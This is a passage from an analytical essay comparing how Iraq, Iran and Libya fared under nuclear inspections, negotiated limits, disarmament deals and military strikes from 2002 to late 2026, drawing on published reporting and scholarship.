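During those four years Western intelligence agencies came to believe that Iraq was secretly rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors returned in late November 2002 under a new Security Council resolution and had until 17 March 2003. In that time IAEA teams made 237 inspections at 148 places, most without notice, and Iraq opened every site they asked to see, including presidential compounds and private homes.

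IAEA inspectors tested the main claims against Iraq and found nothing to support them. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which American officials took to be centrifuge parts, but the inspectors found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. Documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger turned out to be forgeries. Fewer than a third of the old centrifuge team still worked at the company that had replaced it.

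On 27 January 2003, the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the agency had not had time to finish its inspections. He said that with Iraqi cooperation he could provide credible assurance "within the next few months" that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme (UN News' *IAEA chief* (2003)). The invasion began on 19 March.

American search teams then looked for the weapons and made only minor finds, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). David Kay, who first led the search, said that "we were almost all wrong". His successor, Charles Duelfer, concluded that Iraq had abandoned its nuclear effort after the 1991 war and that its ability to restart had "progressively decayed", as the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported.

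An actual nuclear programme therefore cannot explain the invasion, though suspicion of one explains part of it. Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, so officials had reason to doubt a clean report. But if suspicion had been the main motive, they could have tested it by waiting a few months. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the war happened because Iraq's adversaries could not see whether it was arming. By March 2003 inspectors were steadily reducing that uncertainty, but this did not change Washington's decision. American officials' interest in attacking Saddam also predated the evidence they later cited. On the afternoon of 11 September 2001, aides to Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld recorded him asking whether the information was good enough to hit Saddam as well as Osama bin Laden.

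The best argument for invading when Washington did is the Survey Group's finding that Saddam meant to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, and that by 2000 or 2001 he had gone a long way towards undermining the sanctions. But he had no written plan and no team working on one, and he intended to concentrate on missiles and battlefield chemical weapons. The IAEA also had a Council-approved plan to continue unannounced inspections, although the Council might not have kept enforcing it.

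Iraq's military weakness made the invasion possible. Its army had shrunk to about 375,000 troops after 1991, and Saddam's government fell three weeks after the war began. Saddam believed that chemical weapons had kept the coalition from going beyond Kuwait in 1991. In 2003 the Bush administration thought he still had such weapons and invaded anyway, so it must have considered the damage they could do bearable. Iraq's weakness does not explain why Washington invaded it rather than Libya or Syria, which were also weak adversaries. Washington had wanted Saddam gone for years and did not expect heavy losses in removing him.

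## Iran: negotiated limits, then repeated strikes

Iraq admitted inspectors because it had lost a war, whereas Iran negotiated limits on its nuclear program in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions. Those limits went well beyond what the NPT requires. The United States abandoned the agreement three years later, and Iran then enriched far more uranium than the agreement had allowed. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and again from February 2026. Throughout this period, Iran belonged to the NPT and had no known nuclear weapon.

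### What the 2015 agreement limited

The country's secret enrichment plant at Natanz became public in 2002. Iran's nuclear programme kept growing over the next decade, despite Security Council sanctions, the Stuxnet worm and the assassination of several scientists. By 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and could have made enough material for a bomb in two or three months.

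Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the type of atom that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 7 such atoms in every 1,000. A power reactor usually needs 3 to 5 per cent and a bomb about 90 per cent. Most of the effort comes early. To get from natural uranium to 3.67 per cent, centrifuges have to remove about 809 of the 993 other atoms. Reaching 60 per cent means removing about 179 more, and reaching 90 per cent only about 4 more after that. In terms of centrifuge work, uranium at 3.67 per cent is nearly three-quarters of the way to weapons grade, and uranium at 60 per cent is about 98 per cent of the way. Capping the level of enrichment therefore achieves little unless the amount of enriched uranium is also capped.

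The agreement, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, set both caps. Iran negotiated it with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union.

| Subject | Limit under the agreement | Duration | Position in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67 per cent | 15 years | 60 per cent |
| Enriched uranium | About 200 kg | 15 years | About 9,900 kg, including 440.9 kg at 60 per cent |
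| Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | No enrichment | 15 years | Enrichment up to 60 per cent |
| Extra monitoring beyond ordinary safeguards | Centrifuge workshops, uranium mines, undeclared sites | Up to 25 years for some measures | Stopped in 2021 |

Iran also shipped out most of its enriched uranium and removed the core of a reactor at Arak that could have made plutonium. In exchange, the other parties lifted their nuclear sanctions. The negotiators aimed to stretch the time Iran would need to make material for one bomb to about a year. An enforcer would then have had months of warning and a small programme to attack, at sites that inspectors visited. The agreement kept p in the earlier inequality high while giving nobody a reason to strike.

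The agreement's critics objected most to its expiry dates. In *The End of Nuclear Diplomacy* (Council on Foreign Relations, May 2026), Ray Takeyh, a historian of Iran, argues that the string of expiring clauses and the generous sanctions relief left the agreement without lasting support in American politics. He adds that Israel had little confidence in it and doubted that the IAEA could keep track of Iran's progress.

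### The American exit and the rise to 60 per cent

President Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. He restored American sanctions in a campaign of "maximum pressure", hoping for a broader deal that would also cover missiles and Iran's armed allies. European governments stayed in the agreement, but their companies largely stopped trading with Iran for fear of American penalties.

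Iran kept to the limits for another year. From mid-2019 it broke them step by step, announcing each breach and offering to reverse it if sanctions relief returned. It took larger steps after attacks. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who Western agencies believed had led Iran's past weapons work, and Iran's parliament responded with a law requiring enrichment to 20 per cent and an end to the extra inspections. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and Iran began enriching to 60 per cent within days. President Biden kept most of the sanctions, and talks to revive the agreement failed.

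No Iranian power reactor uses uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Iran denied wanting a bomb, and in March 2025 American intelligence agencies publicly assessed that it was not building one. Iran was keeping open the option of building a bomb, and it also used the enriched uranium as a bargaining chip.

It is still disputed whether Iran's stockpile or the American withdrawal from the agreement caused the later strikes. *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial in The Jewish Press, blames the stockpile and Iran's refusal to account for it. The stockpile was the strongest argument for attacking, but Iran had nothing like it when the United States left the agreement, and the caps on enrichment level and stockpile size would have bound Iran until 2031. The withdrawal did not force Iran to enrich to 60 per cent, however, and doing so lost it the sympathy of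 the European governments that had defended the agreement.

### The war of June 2025

By the spring of 2025 Iran and the United States were negotiating again, with a sixth round of talks planned for 15 June. Israel attacked on 13 June, the day after the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance. Its aircraft hit Natanz, sites at Isfahan, air defences and missile launchers. The strikes killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists, the chief of staff of the armed forces, and the commander of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the more powerful of Iran's two militaries.

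Only the United States had bombs heavy enough to reach the underground halls at Fordow. On 22 June, seven American B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 13-tonne bombs on Fordow and Natanz, while a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Iran had launched hundreds of missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people. It responded to the American attack by firing a single salvo of missiles at an American air base in Qatar, after giving warning. A ceasefire began on 24 June.

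Murphy reports for Reuters that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been working at the time. Their effect on the programme is more disputed. Trump said it was "obliterated". A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at a few months, and the Pentagon later put it at up to two years.

American officials also emphasized equipment at Isfahan for turning uranium into metal, a step needed for a weapon. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, replied in a post listed in Arms Control Wonk's *Bombing Iran's bomb* that making uranium metal is not particularly difficult. If he is right, losing that equipment did little to delay a weapon.

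Iran's retaliation had been much milder than many people had feared. Officials in Washington and Israel had watched Iran fire missiles for twelve days without doing unbearable harm, which probably made a second attack look less risky.

### The war that began on 28 February 2026

In January 2026 Iranian security forces killed thousands of people while crushing nationwide protests. The United States assembled its largest force in the region since the invasion of Iraq while resuming talks on the nuclear programme. Those talks were still going on when American and Israeli strikes began on 28 February. The first wave killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989, and several other senior officials.

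The aims went well beyond enrichment. Trump said the purpose was regime change, and he also cited the nuclear danger, Iran's support for armed groups and the killing of protesters. According to Takeyh, the size of the protests had persuaded many in Washington and Israel that a push would bring down the Islamic Republic. He says Israel had another motive because its officials had come to believe that Iran would build a bomb only after its conventional forces recovered. Iran was rebuilding its air defences and missile batteries in February, so waiting would have made an attack more dangerous.

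American forces reported hitting more than 8,000 military targets in the first weeks. Few were nuclear. American and Israeli forces struck Natanz early in March, and American bunker-busting bombs hit it again on 21 March. Israel also said that it had destroyed a hidden underground weapons facility near Tehran, which no inspector has been able to check. Another Israeli strike killed Ali Larijani, one of the most senior officials to survive the first day. The government did not fall, and Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him on 8 March. Analysts saw little sign of defections from the armed forces.

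Iran retaliated far more heavily than it had in 2025. It fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and attacked airports, gas plants and data centres in the Gulf states. After the second strike on Natanz, it hit the Israeli town of Dimona, close to Israel's nuclear research centre, and injured at least 78 people. Its most damaging move was closing the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. Fuel prices rose around the world. By November the American defence department had counted $48.3 billion in military spending on the war.

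The power to retaliate does not always protect a state from attack. Iran could do great damage with conventional weapons, and the United States attacked anyway. Washington may have underestimated that damage after Iran's mild response in 2025, or expected the government to collapse before the damage mounted. Either way, Iran's capacity to retaliate might have protected it better if its enemies had recognised it beforehand.

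### Where fighting and talks stand

Iran, the United States and Israel agreed a ceasefire in April. Talks in Islamabad then failed, and the US Navy blockaded Iran. On 17 June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum to end the war. It lifted both blockades and gave them 60 days to reach a final deal that would limit the nuclear programme and end American sanctions. The two sides could extend that period, but a senior Iranian official said nobody was discussing it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ceasefire extension is not in the cards for US-Iran talks, official says*.

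The memorandum barely lasted into July. After exchanges of fire in late June, an American official said the two sides would stop the attacks, let ships pass and meet again (RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*). The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after attacks on commercial ships in the strait, and each government accused the other of breaking the terms. By late August, Trump had lost interest in the original deal and preferred economic pressure (The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026). Iran insists that ships use a route it controls and has reported that several vessels struck mines. The US Navy escorts tankers through the strait and has again blockaded Iranian ports.

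At the start of December, no direct talks were planned. Ravid (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 4 December that Vice President Vance had met Qatari and Emirati officials to make sure they were giving Tehran the same message. Qatar speaks mainly to Iran's civilian leaders, and the United Arab Emirates mainly to IRGC commanders. Iran wants Washington to lift sanctions and end the blockade before any meeting. Vance's side refuses to make concessions in return for a meeting, and Trump has said he will decide nothing before the new year.

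President Pezeshkian said the same day that Iran was ready for dialogue, although those who claimed to favour it had attacked Iran three times during talks (the Greek news site Newsit). Washington also left an agreement that Iran was keeping. Iran therefore has good reason to think that b, the chance of attack after it stops, is high, which weakens any threat against it.

### What inspectors know and do not know

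In June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, the agency's last firm figure. That stockpile contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency treats 25 kilograms as enough for one bomb, so Iran could make about ten if it enriched the uranium further. Nobody outside Iran has verified where the stockpile is since then. Some of it may be under rubble, and Iran may have moved some before the strikes.

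The agency also knows little about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared to it on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel's attack made that impossible. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network that was among the targets.

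Inspectors' access narrowed with each war. After June 2025 Iran shut them out of the bombed sites but still admitted them to undamaged ones. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that normal safeguards were legally untenable and impracticable while it was under threat. After the June memorandum, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said inspections would go ahead and that he was working out the arrangements (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). But by November his inspectors had reached only the Bushehr power station.

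The Board's vote in September to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years, did not change this. In his 13 November report, Grossi called the attacks an unprecedented situation and suggested "incremental steps" towards normal inspections, Hürriyet Daily News reported. At the Board's meeting the following week, the four Western powers complained that the agency had lost track of the stockpile for a year and a half. They cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle now prevented visits to the bombed sites.

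Iran has changed its conditions for inspections several times. In August its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said inspectors could not enter until the agency had approved a protocol for visiting sites in wartime (Iranian state broadcaster PressTV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026)). On 29 November he said the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026), citing state media). Iran's envoy in Vienna told state media that holding Iran responsible for the disruption blamed the victim (PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)).

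Tehran also claims that information from inspectors could guide the next strike. The fear is understandable, since American officials keep threatening one, and knowing the exact location of the Isfahan plant would help an attacker. But there is no public evidence that inspectors' data was used to choose the targets in 2025, and the main sites had been known for years by then. The NPT also does not let a member suspend inspections because the agency has declined to condemn an attack.

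Iran has a better case when it complains of unequal treatment. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, some governments wanted to suspend Israel from the IAEA. Iran's mission in Vienna, citing declassified American documents, says that Washington prevented a full suspension by threatening to cut the agency's budget (Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*).

### Whether force delayed an Iranian bomb

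Defenders of the strikes can argue that they set back Iran's nuclear program. In June 2025 Iran had thousands of working centrifuges and could have enriched enough of its stockpile for a first bomb in a week or two. A year and a half later there is no sign of a weapon, many experienced scientists are dead, and any large new plant would take years to dig and would be visible from space. If Iran starts to recover, Israel can strike again, which Israeli policymakers call "mowing the grass". Takeyh doubts that this can solve the problem, but concedes that another uprising is certain and may have a better chance now that the strikes have weakened Iran's security forces.

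But Iran had been within weeks of having enough material for a bomb since about 2022 and had not built one. It held back because Khamenei had decided against it, and he resisted calls from the IRGC to change the policy. Takeyh attributes his caution to respect for American power and to knowing how thoroughly foreign spies had penetrated his government. The strikes increased the time Iran would need to build a bomb, but they also killed Khamenei, who had refused to build one. Defenders of the strikes can answer that he was 86 and that his successor would soon have faced the same choice with the plants intact.

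What remains could be enough for a smaller, hidden programme. Takeyh expects Iran to replace large halls under mountains with many small workshops, hoping its enemies would miss some of them. Small workshops could do the enrichment. Outside estimates of Iran's better centrifuges imply that fewer than 200 of them could turn uranium enriched to 60 per cent into enough weapons-grade material for one bomb in about a month. Iran would still need to recover the uranium, turn it into metal and build a working weapon, and its enemies might detect any of those steps.

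The two air campaigns did not meet the conditions that Fuhrmann and Kreps identified in earlier successful raids. Iran makes its own centrifuges, so it can rebuild without a foreign supplier, and its most dangerous material is in containers that a lorry can carry. But Iran has not yet visibly recovered as quickly as Braut-Hegghammer's hypothesis predicts for advanced programmes.

The strikes have probably delayed an Iranian bomb, but nobody can say by how long, because measuring the delay would require inspections at the sites that Iran has closed. The 2015 agreement achieved a delay that inspectors could check, in exchange for sanctions relief. But it depended on the American commitment to it, which lasted less than three years, and its main limits would have ended in 2031. Force could reach facilities that Iran would never have agreed to dismantle, but it has to be repeated, and each round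 has left the attackers with less reliable information about what to hit. Iran's position has also hardened. Before the war it was willing to dilute or export its most enriched uranium in return for sanctions relief and an end to the threat of attack. On 21 November its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called giving up the enriched uranium a red line.

### The debate on leaving the NPT

The wars have made withdrawal from the NPT a more central issue in Iranian politics. During the fighting in June 2025, the foreign ministry said that members of parliament were drafting a bill to leave, though it repeated that Iran opposed weapons of mass destruction. In November 2026 the Assembly of Experts called for withdrawal, which carried more weight because the Assembly had chosen the new supreme leader eight months earlier. State media took up the theme the same day. PressTV's opinion piece *Iran's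 NPT exit debate* (2026) attributes the calls to a loss of confidence in safeguards after repeated attacks on nuclear sites. This is the government's preferred account and also a warning to Western governments, so it is poor evidence of what the leadership intends.

Supporters of withdrawal argue that Iran has had the duties of a member but none of the protection. Iran allowed inspections, and foreign aircraft bombed the sites inspectors had visited. Leaving would end Iran's safeguards agreement, which lasts only as long as its membership, and remove the legal basis for the Board's complaints. Takeyh, a critic of the Iranian government, similarly writes that "those who have the bomb do not get bombed."

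Officials responsible for the nuclear programme have been more cautious. Eslami said on 29 November that Iran had no objection to readmitting inspectors to all its facilities, as before the war, and described their exclusion as a wartime security measure. Leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty would weaken Iran's main legal argument, that Article IV gives it a right to enrich uranium, and would embarrass Russia and China, which defend Iran at the Security Council as a treaty member.

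The three months' notice required to withdraw from the treaty may be the greatest obstacle to Iran leaving. Iran would have to give it with American warships off its coast and Israel already treating the rebuilding of air defences as grounds for attack. The announcement would make the enforcers see Iran as more dangerous before it had any weapon to deter them. By staying in the treaty and keeping inspectors out, Iran gets most of the secrecy that withdrawal would offer without sending that signal.

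## Libya: disarmament by agreement, then overthrow

Unlike Iran, which kept its enrichment plants and had several of them bombed, Libya gave up its whole nuclear programme under a December 2003 agreement, in return for trade and diplomatic relations. Less than eight years later, NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow the government that had made the deal. North Korean and Iranian officials have cited Libya ever since as proof that a weak state should not disarm.

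Muammar Gaddafi took power in a coup in 1969 and began trying to get a nuclear weapon within a year. He tried to buy one from China, then approached Pakistan in 1977 and India in 1979, and all three turned him down. Libya had ratified the NPT in 1975, so buying a weapon from Pakistan or India would have broken the treaty. Libya then spent two decades trying to build its own, mostly in secret.

### Sanctions and the Lockerbie settlement

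President Reagan tried sanctions and force against Gaddafi in the 1980s. He banned imports of Libyan oil, and in April 1986, after Libya helped bomb a Berlin discotheque full of American soldiers, US aircraft struck military sites and Gaddafi's family compound. *Who “Won” Libya?*, a study of American pressure on Libya by Jentleson and Whytock, concludes that the raid failed. Gaddafi used it to rally support at home and went on sponsoring terrorism. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over the Scottish town of Lockerbie and killed 270 people. The study argues that the raid failed partly because Washington publicly demanded a change of policy but was really trying to bring Gaddafi down, so he had little to gain by complying.

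In the 1990s the United States and Britain demanded less of Libya, but the pressure on it grew. They wanted it to hand over two suspects, accept responsibility for the bombing, pay compensation and stop supporting terrorism. Because none of these demands threatened Gaddafi's rule, other governments were easier to win over. The Security Council banned flights and arms sales to Libya in 1992. The next year it froze Libyan funds abroad and barred sales of some oil equipment.

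Libya's economy shrank by 30 per cent in 1993 and hardly grew for the rest of the decade. Low oil prices and bad management caused much of the damage, but American sanctions hurt the oil industry in particular, because it had relied on American technology from the start. The head of Libya's National Oil Corporation said in 1999 that his staff were reconditioning parts from junkyards. Even so, Gaddafi did not give up his weapons. In July 1995 Libya decided to step up its nuclear work, and it was soon buying centrifuges from the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan.

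By 1997 Arab and African governments were pressing for an end to the UN sanctions, and Washington feared that support for them would collapse. In August 1998 the United States and Britain proposed trying the suspects before a Scottish court in the Netherlands. Gaddafi worried that the trial would be used to attack his government, and he sent the two men only after the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, and South Africa's president, Nelson Mandela, had assured him that it would not. They arrived in April 1999, and the Security Council suspended its sanctions. The court convicted one of them in 2001, and in August 2003 Libya agreed to pay the victims' families $2.7 billion.

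The Council formally lifted its sanctions the following month. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States abstained and kept its own sanctions, citing Libya's weapons programmes and its history of terrorism. American intelligence agencies also claimed that Libya had found it easier to buy weapons technology since the Council suspended its sanctions in 1999. With Lockerbie settled, the weapons were the main obstacle to bringing in the American companies Libya needed.

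### Secret talks and a seized cargo

Libya and the United States had been talking in secret, with British help, since May 1999. Martin Indyk, who led the American side, later wrote that Libya offered at the first round to end its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes. The Clinton administration did not pursue the offer. Its intelligence reports described no imminent threat, and the Lockerbie families insisted that their case come first. American officials suspended the talks in 2000 because they feared a leak during the presidential campaign.

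The Bush administration resumed talks with Libya in October 2001. Gaddafi had condemned the September 11 attacks and given Washington a list of suspects, partly because al-Qaida was his enemy too. In August 2002 a British minister, Mike O'Brien, raised the weapons programmes with Gaddafi and got an encouraging answer. The next month Tony Blair and George W. Bush agreed that a deal on weapons would bring normal relations, and Blair wrote to Gaddafi to tell him so. In March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq, Libyan envoys said they were ready to negotiate seriously.

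Libya was still buying equipment in October 2003, when the United States and its allies intercepted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, at the Italian port of Taranto and found centrifuge parts on their way to Libya from the Khan network. Soon afterwards Libya let American and British experts into its laboratories and weapons sites. On 19 December it announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles.

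Tobey (2017) argues in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* that good intelligence persuaded the Libyans that they were unlikely to succeed against adversaries who seemed to know everything. The seizure reduced V, the value of the programme to Libya, by making a bomb less likely.

### Fear of force or a credible exchange

Bush and his vice president, Dick Cheney, credited force for Libya's decision. Cheney called it one of the great by-products of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and noted that it came days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. Some Libyan testimony supports them. Abdel Rahman Shalgham, a former foreign minister under Gaddafi, said that Bush had sent a message in 2001 threatening to destroy the weapons if Libya did not get rid of them.

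The timing of Libya's announcement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the final round of talks had already been running for nine months and Blair's letter was more than a year old. Richard Armitage, Bush's deputy secretary of state, said that Saddam's capture had nothing to do with the decision. Indyk argues that Libya did not need a war in Iraq to make it disarm, because it had offered to disarm four years earlier.

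But Libya's behaviour after 1999 weakens Indyk's argument. In September 2000, sixteen months after the offer, Libya received two advanced centrifuges from the Khan network. It then ordered 5,000 more and later raised the order to 10,000. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a review of the whole programme, dates the first large deliveries of parts to December 2002. Either Gaddafi did not mean the offer, or he kept the programme going until he was offered something for ending it. The invasion of Iraq is an obvious candidate for what changed his mind between 2000 and 2003, along with the Lockerbie settlement and the seized cargo.

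Jentleson and Whytock accept that force was a factor in Libya's disarmament, though probably not the most important one. They suggest that the war in Iraq may even have made Libya feel safer, because it tied down the American military. In their account, pressure short of war works when the demands are in proportion to the means of pressure (proportionality), when concessions bring rewards (reciprocity), and when the target believes that refusing will have consequences (coercive credibility). Reagan's policy met only the last condition, but by 2003 American and British policy met all three.

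Their best evidence is that Libya repeatedly asked for reassurance that the United States wanted it to change its policy, not its government. It asked before it handed over the Lockerbie suspects and again before it accepted civil liability for the bombing. The same question was one of the last obstacles to the weapons deal. These requests suggest that a threat without that reassurance would have failed. They don't prove that fear was unimportant, since a government moved mainly by fear of invasion would have asked for the same thing. *They Will Laugh at Us*, a book chapter on the pressure on Libya, argues that as long as Washington wanted Gaddafi gone, the two sides had nothing to bargain over. Once it dropped that aim, it still had to convince him that it would not attack him even if he complied.

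The invasion of Iraq probably raised Libya's risk of attack if it kept trying to build nuclear weapons. But it could easily have raised the risk after disarming as well, because by the autumn of 2003 Washington seemed to have invaded a state that had already disarmed. Gaddafi therefore needed a promise from London and Washington before he could believe that disarming would leave Libya at low risk.

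Libya could accept an imperfect promise because V, the value of the bomb to Libya, was small. Peck, drawing on Braut-Hegghammer's history of the programme, reports that the Libyan government studied the costs and benefits of nuclear weapons in the late 1980s and 1990s. Officials came to see the bomb as a passive deterrent that could bring no positive gains, so giving it up in exchange for American oil technology was not a great sacrifice.

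### What Libya gave up and what it got

Libya admitted that its nuclear programme had been meant for weapons since the mid-1980s and opened ten secret sites to inspectors. In January 2004 American planes carried about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment to a government laboratory in Tennessee, and more followed in March. Ploughshares' *How We Dodged Libya's Nuclear Bullet* lists more than 4,000 centrifuges among the items removed, along with missiles and over 15 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Most of the centrifuges can only have been casings and other parts rather than complete machines, because the IAEA found that Libya had received no rotors, the spinning tubes that do the enriching, for the advanced machines on order.

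| Step towards a bomb | What Libya had by December 2003 |
|---|---|
| Uranium | 2,263 tonnes of ore concentrate, bought from Niger between 1978 and 1981 |
| Turning uranium into the gas that centrifuges use | A plant that could do part of the process and had never run; about 2 tonnes of gas bought abroad |
| Enrichment | 20 complete centrifuges of an older model and parts for 200 more, but no finished cascade (a linked group of centrifuges); parts for advanced machines, without rotors |
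| Plutonium | A small amount, separated in laboratory experiments |
| Weapon | A design on paper, and no ability to make the components |

The gas contained roughly 10 kilograms of uranium-235, less than half of what the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb. Libya had worked on centrifuges since the early 1980s and first ran one successfully in October 2000. Intelligence agencies had estimated that Libya could build a warhead by 2007, but later decided they had overestimated its abilities. ElBaradei guessed that Libya was three to seven years from a weapon.

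In return, Libya got better relations rather than a guarantee of its defence. According to Jentleson and Whytock, Gaddafi wanted an assurance that the United States would drop its aim of removing him if he gave up the weapons, and the British brokered the final terms. His son Saif al-Islam later said that the United States had offered security guarantees, but Washington never published one. Britain came closest in 2006, when it promised to seek Security Council action if another state attacked Libya with chemical or biological weapons, and to help strengthen Libya's defences. None of the known promises covered a revolt inside Libya.

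Libya did receive the economic and diplomatic rewards. The United States lifted most of its remaining sanctions in September 2004, and in 2006 it restored full diplomatic relations and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Libya sat on the Security Council in 2008 and 2009. Gaddafi still thought he had received too little, and in 2009 he briefly held up a shipment of enriched uranium that he had agreed to send abroad.

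Libya largely kept its side of the nuclear bargain. By 2008 the IAEA considered the issues it had raised to be settled, and it reported that Libya had given inspectors more access than its agreements required. Gaddafi was less open about chemical weapons. By early 2011 Libya had destroyed only about half of the mustard gas it had declared, and after Gaddafi's overthrow the new government found mustard gas shells that he had hidden.

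### The uprising and the NATO campaign

In February 2011, soon after revolts had brought down the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, protests against Gaddafi broke out in the eastern city of Benghazi and quickly became an armed rebellion. By mid-March government forces had retaken much of their lost territory and were closing in on Benghazi. The Arab League had asked for a no-fly zone. On 17 March the Security Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Russia, China, Germany, India and Brazil abstaining. It allowed member states to use "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, but ruled out a foreign occupation force.

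American, British and French forces began their attacks on 19 March, and NATO took command at the end of the month. The NATO operation lasted seven months (Wedgwood and Dorn, 2015, *NATO's Libya Campaign 2011*). The resolution did not mention removing Gaddafi, but in April the American, British and French leaders publicly said that he had to go, and the bombing continued long after Benghazi was safe. Gaddafi tried to persuade NATO to stop by pointing to his voluntary disarmament. Rebels took Tripoli in August. On 20 October NATO aircraft hit his convoy as he fled the town of Sirte. Rebel fighters captured him and almost certainly killed him.

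Scholars disagree about whether the intervention was justified. The usual defence is that it prevented a bloodbath in Benghazi, a view that *A Model Humanitarian Intervention?* sets out and then disputes. The Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya*, a summary of the same research, argues that the uprising was violent from the start and that Gaddafi did not target civilians. It claims that NATO mainly wanted to overthrow him, and that the intervention made the war about six times as long and much deadlier. These estimates assume that Gaddafi would have won quickly and spared the losers if NATO had stayed out, which nobody can check. The claim about NATO's aim is better supported, because the leaders stated it themselves. Russia and China also complained that NATO had gone beyond its mandate.

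### From warning to "Libya model"

Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament deal "an invasion tactic to disarm the country" (quoted in the Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On*). Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, said Iran would not follow Gaddafi's path and had increased its nuclear efforts instead. In 2016 North Korea's state news agency named Saddam and Gaddafi as rulers who were destroyed after giving up their nuclear programmes.

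Some Americans agreed. Carpenter, a foreign-policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, wrote in *How Washington Encourages Nuclear Proliferation* (2013) that lacking nuclear weapons had only made Gaddafi's fall easier and more certain. He conceded that Iran and North Korea might have wanted the bomb anyway because of their regional rivals.

Other Americans had long held up Libya as an example. Cirincione and Prasad (2004), in *One Year Later in Libya*, called it a model for changing a regime's behaviour rather than the regime. In April 2018 John Bolton, newly appointed as President Trump's national security adviser, said that he had the "Libya model" of 2003 and 2004 in mind for North Korea, meaning that Pyongyang should hand over its weapons and equipment before getting its rewards. Yet Jentleson and Whytock report that in 2003 British officials had persuaded the White House to keep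 Bolton out of the Libyan negotiations, and that he apparently learned of the deal only shortly before it was announced. He was right that most of the equipment left Libya before the United States eased its sanctions. But by then the two sides had spent more than four years trading smaller concessions over Lockerbie, which gave each some reason to trust the other.

On 16 May 2018 a North Korean vice foreign minister, Kim Kye-gwan, rejected the comparison, saying that Libya had only been starting a programme whereas North Korea already had nuclear weapons. He threatened to reconsider the planned summit between Trump and Kim Jong Un. Trump then disowned the Libya model, but he seemed to think it meant the 2011 war, which he called a "total decimation". He added that something similar would probably happen to North Korea if it refused a deal. Vice President Mike Pence repeated the warning, a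 North Korean official publicly insulted him, and on 24 May Trump cancelled the summit. He reinstated it a week later, and the two leaders met in Singapore on 12 June.

Trump's warning had the history backwards, since Gaddafi had accepted a deal and NATO had attacked him anyway. That made Libya a very poor comparison to offer a government trying to judge its risk of attack after disarming.

### How well the lesson holds

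North Korea argues that Gaddafi fell because he disarmed. That is true only if Libya would have had a usable weapon by 2011 had it refused the deal, and if that weapon would have kept NATO away.

The evidence suggests that Libya would not have had a weapon before the overthrow. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, writes that its programme failed repeatedly over three decades. Gaddafi would also have had to finish it without his main supplier, because Western intelligence agencies had already infiltrated the Khan network when they seized the cargo in October 2003. ElBaradei guessed that Libya would have had a weapon between 2006 and 2010, but he did so before inspectors had established how much was missing. Refusing the deal might also have led to an attack on the programme, since Libya was no better able to retaliate than Syria was in 2007.

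North Korea is probably right that a nuclear bomb would have deterred an attack on Libya, had Libya managed to get one. Braut-Hegghammer thinks that states would have been much more reluctant to bomb a nuclear-armed Libya. Its Scud-B missiles had a range of only about 300 kilometres, barely enough to reach the Italian island of Lampedusa, but a nuclear weapon that might hit a NATO ship or base would still have greatly raised D, the damage from retaliation. Chemical weapons did not deter NATO, which attacked in 2011 even though Gaddafi still had several tonnes of mustard gas.

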